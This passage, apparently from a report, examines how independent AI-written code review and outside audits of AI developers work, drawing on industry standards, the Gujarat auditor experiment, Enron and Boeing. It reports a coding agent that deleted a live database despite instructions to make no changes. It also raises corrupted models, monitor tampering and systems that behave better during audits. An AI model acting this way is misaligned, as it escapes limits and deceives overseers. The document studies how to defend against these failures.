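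When software is rebuilt to check it, the chain of checks ends with a second compiler, a comparison of files and the people who read the source. The model's weights still have to be taken on trust. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting any statement that it is safe.

### How well people review AI-written code

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave participants several security-related programming tasks in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, the best-known early study of people working with coding assistants. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistants of 2022 were far weaker than today's, and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, so the result is useful mainly as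 a warning that confidence is poor evidence of security.

A more recent experiment suggests that this overconfidence also occurs without an AI assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant produced a fully secure solution to either of two tasks, with or without AI. On the first task, only three people in the group without AI and one in the group with it acknowledged that their solution was insecure. On the second, five and two did. These differences are too small to show that AI made the overconfidence worse.

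In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool. Reviewers spent longer on a passage when it had the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. But the distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, didn't change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many the reviewers found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

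*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 447 engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Each piece was labelled with its author's seniority and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings, possibly because nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves.

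Engineers did rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure when the label named a senior author. The effect was small and didn't differ significantly between junior and senior reviewers. A second reviewer from the same company would probably have shared the bias, so hiding the label would help more than adding a reviewer. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one.

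### Why the reviewer should judge first

In many companies a person reads the auditor's report before looking at the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested how this affects reviewers in a study of 29 professional developers. Some reviewed code on their own, and others started from a review that ChatGPT had written or appeared to have written. The second group adopted 89% of the issues in that review and concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. They saved no time, because they had to check its comments, and it did little to help them find serious problems.

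This matters most when the auditor has missed something. Suppose the auditor misses 20% of faults and a person working alone misses 30%. If they fail independently, 6% of faults get past both. But if the person first reads that the auditor found nothing, skims the code and misses 80% of the faults the auditor missed, 16% get past both. The person's ability hasn't changed, so they would still miss 30% of faults in a test without the auditor's report.

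The remedy is to have the human reviewer judge the code before seeing the auditor's findings. The reviewer reads the specification and the code, without the generator's explanation, and records a verdict with reasons. The reviewer can change the verdict after seeing the findings, but the system keeps both versions. Over time, the first verdicts show how often the reviewer catches what the auditor misses.

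Ghanem predicts that a person's ρ against an AI generator will be higher when the person sees the machine's verdict first. He cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine's answer if they had to form their own judgment before seeing it. Nobody has yet tested the prediction for code review.

Developers may not welcome the change. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at WirelessCar Sweden, which compared two kinds of AI review tool, mostly preferred to see the AI's review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the code change was. Their preference shows that this order is convenient, but not that it catches more faults. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed worried that relying too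 much on AI would make reviews shallower. They had useful strategies for the other severe problems they reported, but none for this one.

Judging first takes time, so a company can't do it for every change when agents write most of the code. Ghanem would require it for code that handles logins, encryption or permissions. Changes that are easy to undo and have passed reliable automatic checks could go ahead without individual approval, and people would inspect a sample afterwards. He expects this to catch more faults than asking people to approve everything, because people who approve a long stream of mostly good changes stop looking closely, but this prediction is also untested.

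Planted faults can show whether reviewers are still paying attention, and give them practice. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course in which the AI assistant's answers sometimes contained small, realistic bugs, so students would get used to checking its code. A company that does the same with working engineers must make sure the planted faults never reach customers.

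Ghanem suggests an even simpler warning sign, a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes. If 1.2% of an auditor's approvals are wrong, as in the example of 1,000 changes, a reviewer who confirms 1,000 approvals without objecting has probably let through about 12 faulty changes.

### Three functions left to people

Ghanem accepts that other models, analysers and proofs can provide much of the independence that people once did. He argues that people still have three functions, none of which involves approving every change.

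Every automatic check compares code with a stated requirement. If the requirement is wrong or leaves out a case, code can satisfy every check and still do harm. For example, the company that will use a leap year function should decide whether it follows the Gregorian or the Julian calendar. A model can point out the ambiguity or draft a better specification, but it isn't entitled to decide what the company wants.

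Present rules make people or organisations responsible for an AI system's risks, never the system itself, though Ghanem acknowledges that a country could change its law. Making people responsible also has a practical benefit, because people who expect to justify a decision tend to take more care over it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more thoroughly.

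**Halting the system.** If an attacker has corrupted the models that write, review and test the code, no check that depends on those models is reliable. Someone needs to be able to stop the process without relying on them. A simple automatic monitor can trigger the stop, but a person has to choose its threshold and decide whether to trust it. The stop also has to come before the damage is done. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite being told to make no changes. The company recovered the data only because the platform had kept a snapshot.

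### The objection that people share blind spots too

People learn from the same textbooks and copy the same habits. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 student programmers worked separately and still made the same mistakes. If correlated errors are a reason to distrust an AI model that audits another, they seem an equally good reason to distrust people.

Ghanem replies that the relevant overlap is between the errors of the reviewer and those of the model that wrote the code, not the errors people share with one another. He expects this overlap to be smaller because people and models learn in different ways. As evidence, he notes that small changes to an input that reliably fool AI classifiers affect people much less. This evidence isn't about code and may not apply to it, because coding models learn largely from programs that people wrote.

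Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that people and models miss different bugs. Claude Opus 5 missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before a change merged, but about 36% of the bugs that had got past them. The two sets came from different sources and may contain different kinds of bug, and some bugs are hard for everyone. Still, a person and a model evidently struggle with some of the same code. Ghanem himself says that a person's independence from a model needs to be measured, just as it does for any other pair.

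Of the three functions, the objection is weakest against the right to decide what the code should do, because people don't have to be infallible to hold that right. A company's own expert may forget about the year 2100 and get the specification wrong. But nobody else is better placed to say what the company wanted, so the remedy is to ask more people, or to have a model list unusual cases for the expert to settle.

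Accountability is more vulnerable, because a person can accept responsibility for code without understanding it. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such approval doesn't require understanding. They analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output was rising while people wrote fewer review comments per line.

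They propose a *comprehension audit* to deal with this. Independent examiners choose an important piece of work and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. As a group, the team must thoroughly understand the design and how the implementation behaves, but they needn't explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. If they fail, work on that piece and any release that depends on it stop until they have fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. No company has reported how this works in practice. The audit could establish that somebody understands the code, but a team can understand a design thoroughly and still share the mistaken thinking behind it.

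Human authority ends the regress because somebody has to make the final decision, whether or not they make it well. Much then depends on that person's attention, knowledge and motives. The power to halt the system depends especially on what the person can see. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who reported the bugs in Lean, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". A person who learns about the system only from its own reports may never find a reason to stop it. Whoever holds the power to halt it needs outside evidence, such as customer reports of failures or an alarm that uses no model, and must be able to use that power without risking their position.

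## Who appoints and pays the auditor

People seldom use their power to halt a system if they could lose their job for it. The same pressure can weaken an auditing module, because people build it and choose its settings. Suppose a company has one team for its coding agent and another for its auditor, and both report to a manager who has promised customers a release in March. The auditor runs on another vendor's model and starts a fresh session for every review, and its coincident-failure ratio in tests is 1. In February its alarms begin to delay the release. The manager has the auditing team raise the confidence threshold for blocking a change, and moves two of the team's engineers to the coding agent. The auditor still detects the same faults but now lets many of them through.

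This weakness comes from who manages the auditing team, who controls its budget and whose deadline it has to meet, so comparing the two models would not have revealed it.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE (2005), the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, addresses this problem in its standard 1012. The standard covers *verification and validation*, which means checking that software meets its requirements and that it serves its intended use. It distinguishes three kinds of independence:

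- **Technical.** The checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, or test any tools they share with the developers, in case a fault in the tool hides a fault in the software.
- **Managerial.** The checkers belong to a separate organisation. They decide what to examine, how and when, and they send their findings to the developers and the program's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
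- **Financial.** An organisation independent of the developers controls the checkers' budget, so a late project can't use up the money.

The auditor in the example had only the first kind of independence. Even that is harder to establish for AI, because a generator and an auditor that run on the same model in effect share a tool. IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use from testing, but a popular AI model should not be exempt on that basis, because its popularity is no evidence that it catches the generator's faults.

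The standard also describes five common arrangements and rates each one.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation checks the software | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified: the checkers report to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated: a separate organisation works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
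| Internal: the developer's own staff check it, preferably not those who wrote it | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's staff mainly check that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical arrangement for software whose failure could kill people. These ratings come from the 2004 edition. IEEE (2025) has since published a revision, and Ghanem still describes the standard using the same three kinds of independence.

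NASA set up a separate programme for independent software checks in 1993, acting on recommendations made after the Challenger space shuttle accident. NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in its software engineering handbook, requires independent checks for all human spaceflight projects, projects that cost more than $1 billion and certain others. The checkers choose their own scope, methods and schedule, and they can't belong to a company associated with the developer. According to NASA's *IV&V Organization*, the programme's director reports directly to the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance, who is outside the management of individual missions.

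The separation has limits. The programme gets its administrative support from Goddard Space Flight Center, which also develops spacecraft, and it negotiates with each project how that project will be checked. If NASA can't fund the checks for a project that qualifies, the project has to pay for them, which makes it the checkers' customer, or obtain a formal waiver, in which case nobody does the checks.

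### More distance for more danger

Complete separation is expensive, so some standards require it only where a failure would do the most harm. The international standards body for electrical technology set out such a scheme in a draft of its standard 61508 (IEC, 1997). The standard covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor before it overheats. Each system has a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with level 4 requiring the highest reliability. The level determines how independent the system's safety assessor must be.

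| Safety integrity level | Minimum for a familiar, standard design | Minimum for a new or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

A companion part of the draft, also from IEC (1997), defines the terms. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the work, and an independent organisation is separate "by management and other resources". For some stages of a project, the draft instead bases the assessor's required level of independence on the possible consequences, which range from a minor injury to the deaths of very many people.

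The draft "highly recommended" these minimums and let a company use a lower one if it recorded its reasons. Yokogawa, which sells such assessments, quotes the table from the 2010 edition in *Functional Safety Assessments*. That edition keeps the same grades but labels each as either the minimum required or insufficient.

The draft's reasons for choosing the right-hand column include a lack of experience with similar designs, unfamiliar technology and a lack of standard features. An agent that rewrites its own program would almost always belong in that column by these criteria.

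The independent organisation can be a unit of the same company if it has the skills and is separate from the main developers in management and resources, according to guidance from the standards body reprinted in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required For Functional*. ABB's *Functional safety assessment* (2009) shows how one engineering company applied the grades. At levels 1 and 2, the assessor could come from the same engineering centre as the designers if they were outside the design team. At level 3, a separate competency centre acting for senior management did the assessment. ABB chose the less demanding column because its centres used standard, certified components and had built similar systems before.

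ABB's reasons are plausible, but the company judged how novel its own designs were and then supplied the assessor. This arrangement protects an assessor from the project's managers but offers less protection if senior management wants the project finished on time.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence of how much separation affects what auditors report comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting factories to hire private firms to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed that arrangement for about half of the factories in their study, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

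The old system had safeguards. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and it could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

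The study covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
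4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Of the auditors' readings at these factories, 29% falsely showed that the factory met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which would look less suspicious than a sudden fall in pollution. Under the new system, the rate of false reports of compliance was 23 percentage points (80%) lower, at about 6%.

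In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, pollution at the factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move an average factory to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found the improvement. A firm with the same staff and skills reported more honestly when the factory neither chose nor paid it. Incompetence therefore can't explain all the false reports, and better training alone would not have prevented them.

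The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each part supports the others. Without repeat readings, a factory could bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win business. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the work would have reason to skip it.

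Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but doing the job properly cost an estimated 26,000 more than skipping the measurements. The repeat readings probably gave auditors a stronger reason to be honest. If an auditor falsified ten readings and the colleges had a 20% chance of repeating each one, the chance that they would repeat at least one was 89%.

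### Enron's auditor and the law that followed

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that were supposedly separate from it. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

A special committee of Enron's board reported in February 2002 that Andersen had helped structure some of the transactions it later audited. Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of partnerships, in addition to its audit fees. The committee concluded from the evidence it had that Andersen failed to meet its professional responsibilities as auditor. In July 2002, a Senate subcommittee found that the board had failed to ensure Andersen's independence because it let the firm do consulting and internal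 auditing as well. Andersen said that Enron had withheld information about one partnership, so the fees may not fully explain the audit failures.

Enron could also influence who did the auditing. Carl Bass, a technical specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. According to documents released by a House committee, Andersen took him off Enron matters in 2001 after Enron complained. Andersen had an employee who could see the problem and was willing to object, but he had no protection from the client.

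Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Its main rules on auditor independence are these:

- Section 201 bars a firm from doing eight kinds of work for a company while auditing it. They include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, internal auditing and management functions. Other services, including tax advice, remain legal if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.
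- Section 203 makes the lead audit partner and the reviewing partner leave a client's audit after five years.
- Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.
- Section 301 makes a committee of independent directors responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Section 104 requires the board to inspect firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. The board chooses which audits to examine and reviews how each firm controls the quality of its work. A compulsory levy on public companies and others funds the board, so no audit firm can withhold its inspector's pay.

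These inspections resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat. The board reported that in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That share overstates the problem across all audits, since the board chooses many of the audits it examines because they are riskier.

Public companies still choose and pay their auditors, although directors now make the choice instead of executives. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Gujarat's old system required rotation and still produced many false reports, so rotation is at best a partial remedy.

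### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. Boeing selected them and paid their salaries, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work.

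Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification work independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the agency. The US transport department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's certification unit didn't ensure that its members were independent enough.

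A 2020 report by the House transportation committee describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of these representatives said they had faced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

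Boeing also made MCAS more powerful partway through development. The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. CrossAudit prevents a similar gap by tying each approval to one exact version of the code.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each representative individually and made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the representatives' work. The law gave representatives some managerial independence but little financial independence, because they remained on the manufacturer's payroll.

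### Who sells the code reviewer

A company that wants an AI reviewer for AI-written code can buy one from the developer of the tool that wrote the code or from a separate firm. The separate firm's reviewer may run on the same model as that tool or on a different one.

| Arrangement | Technical independence | Independence from the generator's developer |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's developer sells the reviewer | Often weak, since both may use the same model | None |
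| A separate firm uses a different model | Possibly better, but someone has to measure it | Strong |
| A separate firm uses the generator's model | Weak, apart from different prompts and tools | Partial, since the firm depends on the developer for its model |

Greptile sells AI code review and refuses to sell code generation. Its co-founder Gupta (2025) explains the refusal in *Software Needs An Independent Auditor* by imagining that Greptile also made a coding tool, GrepIDE. He asks whether Greptile's reviewer could catch GrepIDE's bugs, and whether it would examine GrepIDE's code as strictly as a competitor's.

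On ability, Gupta expects the two products to share methods for searching a codebase, prompting patterns and perhaps some software, and so to tend to make the same mistakes. He compares this with cloud computing, where many companies buy monitoring from a separate firm because a cloud provider's own monitoring tends to fail when its other services do. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows the weakness of the third arrangement. A review firm that licenses the generator's model could make the same mistakes as the generator, just as a monitoring firm that rented all its servers from the cloud provider it monitors could go down with it.

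Gupta argues that customers would judge GrepIDE partly by how few comments its code received in review. The company would therefore gain if its reviewer left fewer comments, and its engineers might make the reviewer more lenient without intending to. He compares this to Andersen, which advised on the structures that it later audited. He says Sarbanes-Oxley bars an audit firm from providing its client with any other service. This overstates the law, which still permits tax advice and other approved work.

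Gupta has a commercial interest in this argument, because Greptile would gain if customers refused to buy a reviewer and a generator from the same company. He also gives no measurements of leniency. A developer that sells both also has a reason to make its reviewer strict, because customers who pay for reviews expect them to find problems. A firm that sells only reviews has the same reason, and it also gains if customers believe that AI-written code is full of bugs.

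An auditing product could miss more faults in its own vendor's code because the vendor made it lenient for commercial reasons, or because the auditing model tends to miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. The miss rate alone wouldn't show which, but a tester could find out by comparing what the auditing model finds with what the product reports. If the model finds the faults in its vendor's code but the product drops them or grades them as minor more often than similar faults in other code, the vendor's settings are responsible.

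### The customer's own interest

Gupta's argument covers the reviewer's independence from the company that makes the generator, but not from the customer who deploys the code. Gujarat's auditors were also separate firms with no stake in the factories they audited, but they filed false reports because the factories hired them.

Most software companies have a better reason to want an accurate audit than those factories had. An honest audit could get a factory fined or closed, while a company that hears about a bug before release can fix it cheaply. A company that bears the cost of its own faults loses by hiring a lenient reviewer. The conflict of interest becomes serious when a fault harms someone else, such as customers whose data it exposes, or when the company needs a clean report to show a buyer or regulator.

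OpenAI's formula for when to report a finding gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. In the earlier example, a correct finding saved an hour, and the reviewer had to be more than 37.5% sure before reporting it. Suppose the same fault would also waste nine hours of the company's customers' time. Counting those hours lowers the threshold to about 5%. A reviewer tuned to suit the engineering team will therefore leave out every finding it is between 5% and 37.5% sure of, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

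Teams often have this kind of control, for example through the rules file in Anthropic's Code Review. This is convenient and probably reduces false alarms. But IEEE's definition of managerial independence requires the checkers to choose what they examine and to report their findings without restriction.

A company could copy much of the Gujarat system internally. A risk or security department that doesn't answer to product managers would choose several reviewers, set their thresholds and pay for them from its own budget. It would assign each change to one of them at random, so that an engineering team couldn't keep choosing the most lenient one. Other reviewers would re-examine a random sample of changes, including approved ones. Since an AI reviewer isn't paid, the department could link the pay of the company that tunes it to the results of these re-examinations.

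The payment rule for code reviewers should count recall and false positives separately. The Gujarat formula averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the colleges' readings, so a reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel out one that was too low for another. Similarly, if a company paid a code reviewer for reporting the right total number of faults, false alarms could make up for missed faults.

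Gujarat is also only one example, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Random assignment has a drawback in code review that it may not have had there. If one reviewer is much better than the others at finding a particular generator's faults, sending it only some of the changes will let more faults through.

### The advantage of insiders

The main objection to a separate auditor is that insiders know the system better. IEEE lists access to these insiders as the benefit of internal checking, which it accepts when their knowledge outweighs an outsider's objectivity. In tests by Yang and colleagues, AI reviewers did worse on private code partly because they lacked such knowledge, which supports the objection.

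A generator's developer may have a further advantage because it can study its model's past failures across many customers and train its reviewer to look for them. An outside firm sees only its own customers' code, but if those customers use several generators, the firm can learn from a wider range of mistakes.

But an independent auditor can still have inside knowledge. The draft of standard 61508 requires that assessors, however independent, have access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment. IEEE recommends that even a fully separate organisation work closely with the developers, so that its findings reach them quickly. NASA's checkers have spent years, and in some cases decades, learning the systems they examine. For an AI auditor, the equivalent would be access to the whole codebase, its history and records of past failures. The generator's explanation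 of a change is riskier to share, because it could mislead the auditor.

The 737 MAX shows why an inspector needs both access to a manufacturer's records and the freedom to report problems without depending on the manufacturer for promotion. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft far better than the FAA did, and some of them knew about the alarming simulator result, but they depended on Boeing for promotion. An outside inspector without access to Boeing's records might have missed the result.

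## Outside and multi-party audits of AI developers

An outside inspector of an AI developer also needs the company's internal records, but there are far too many to read. Suppose a company deploys 5,000 code changes a day, most of them written by its own models. At 20 minutes per change, reading them all would take about 210 people working full time. An outside body can instead audit the deployment gate by examining how it works, what records it keeps and whether a sample of its decisions was right, much as a financial auditor tests a company's payment controls without checking every invoice.

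### One audit of a gate, from contract to follow-up

In an invented example, the company's gate approves 400,000 changes in three months, and an outside auditor arrives to examine them.

The contract names the period, the programs and the versions of the gate that the auditor will examine, and gives a reason for each exclusion. This scope matters because an auditor can be right about the part it examined and wrong about the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error". For example, a company might run a strict gate for its customers' product and a lax one for the code that trains its next model. The auditor should therefore first ask for a list of every way code can reach real use, including any emergency route that skips review. It should also be free to widen the scope if the answers look odd.

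The auditor needs access to the gate's program, prompts and thresholds, its log of verdicts, and every case in which a person overrode a verdict. It also needs to interview engineers, because practice may differ from policy. If the code is secret, the auditor can read it on the company's computers, at its premises. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should assume the worst, as auditors in other fields do.

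The auditor then draws two samples. For one, it picks 300 running program versions and checks whether each has a valid approval. It starts from the running code because a change that bypassed the gate may have left no trace in the gate's records. If all 300 have a valid approval, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of running versions lack one.

For the other sample, reviewers examine 300 approved changes without seeing the gate's findings. If they find six faulty changes, the best estimate is that 2% of approvals are wrong. Because of sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 3,000 to 17,000 of the 400,000 approved changes. This range covers only faults that the reviewers can recognise.

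Random sampling is very unlikely to find a single hidden back door, because a sample of 300 changes has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any particular one. The auditor should therefore read every override and every change to the gate, the tests and the agents' permissions. It should also test the gate with planted faults, using a lock that prevents them from being deployed.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to give the audit's scope, level of confidence, conclusions and reasoning, and recommendations. Under their proposal, the company can correct factual errors in a draft, and its replies are recorded. The board receives the full report, and the public gets a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

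An audit's findings go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that expire automatically when an important assumption stops holding. In the example, a new generator, a new reviewing model or a higher threshold for blocking would end the certificate. The auditor should also return to check repairs. After a review at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company told the reviewers that it had fixed the problems affecting its production systems, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

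### Proposals for auditing whole companies

Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal. Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The proposal covers *frontier* developers, those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

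| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One AI system through an outside interface, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
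| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus hardware and surprise inspections, by several separately chosen teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they judged that level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 not yet feasible. The upper levels address the "Volkswagen problem", which Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss in an interview. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and a dishonest AI developer could likewise show its auditors a better-behaved system than the one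 it uses.

The audit in the invented example would roughly reach level 2. The auditor checks samples directly but assumes that they are representative and that the company isn't actively deceptive.

The proposal also sets rules for auditor independence. Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company, and people who move between the company and an audit firm, in either direction, must first observe a cooling-off period. An audit firm shouldn't depend heavily on one client. Other professions often treat it as a risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but AI auditors may find such a limit hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. Payment can never depend on the audit's result, and from level 3 it must come from someone other than the audited company. Brundage and colleagues would also create a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the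 accounting board that Congress set up after Enron.

Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal, which is a reason to look critically at its claims about how much auditing the industry needs.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, focuses on how developers use AI internally. It recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to the company's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Their assessments would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment. Of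 these, permissions matter most for a deployment gate, because they determine whether an agent can bypass it.

An audit is possible only if the developer has kept the evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as whether an AI system and the processes behind it can be checked systematically and independently against set standards. Auditability depends on documents, logs and traceable data. It differs from explainability, so an outsider can audit a gate even if nobody can explain why its model flagged one change and missed another. The paper describes developers who regard record-keeping as slow and optional. A gate that automatically writes a receipt for every change would remove part of that obstacle.

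The proposals differ in how much they cover code that never leaves the company. Brundage and colleagues include internal deployment, and GovAI makes it the main subject. Verma and colleagues use the EU's AI Act as their reference and deal mostly with checks on products before they go on the market. An audit limited to products could miss a faulty change to the program that trains or tests the next model.

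### What outside reviewers have done

Government institutes were among the first to get early access to models. The American and British AI safety institutes each ran their own tests on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, cyber security, software development and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Brundage and colleagues report that the two governments' testing has found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so a developer can't cut their budgets, but it could decline to give them early access.

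In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models, and both published their findings that August. A rival has the skill and some motive to find problems, but it also knows that the other company will test its models in return. These tests examined how the models behaved, but not either company's deployment gate.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI agents, has done most of the outside reviews of developers' internal use of AI. Donations pay for most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it significant free use of their models. The companies agreed to each review voluntarily.

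METR's series on Anthropic's risk reports began with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But it found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak, and said it was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

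In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR (2026) published its original review along with the updated one, so readers could see what METR had objected to before Anthropic made its changes.

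Reviewers worked under quite different terms in 2026:

| Review | Access | Rules on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | The most capable internal models, and information on how each company used and monitored AI | Companies couldn't veto the joint report, but could redact their own information or leave the project silently |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documents and some staff, for one researcher from each group | A private 61-page report and a broad public summary; OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers couldn't disclose the redactions |
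| METR on Anthropic's report on misalignment, published in October | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
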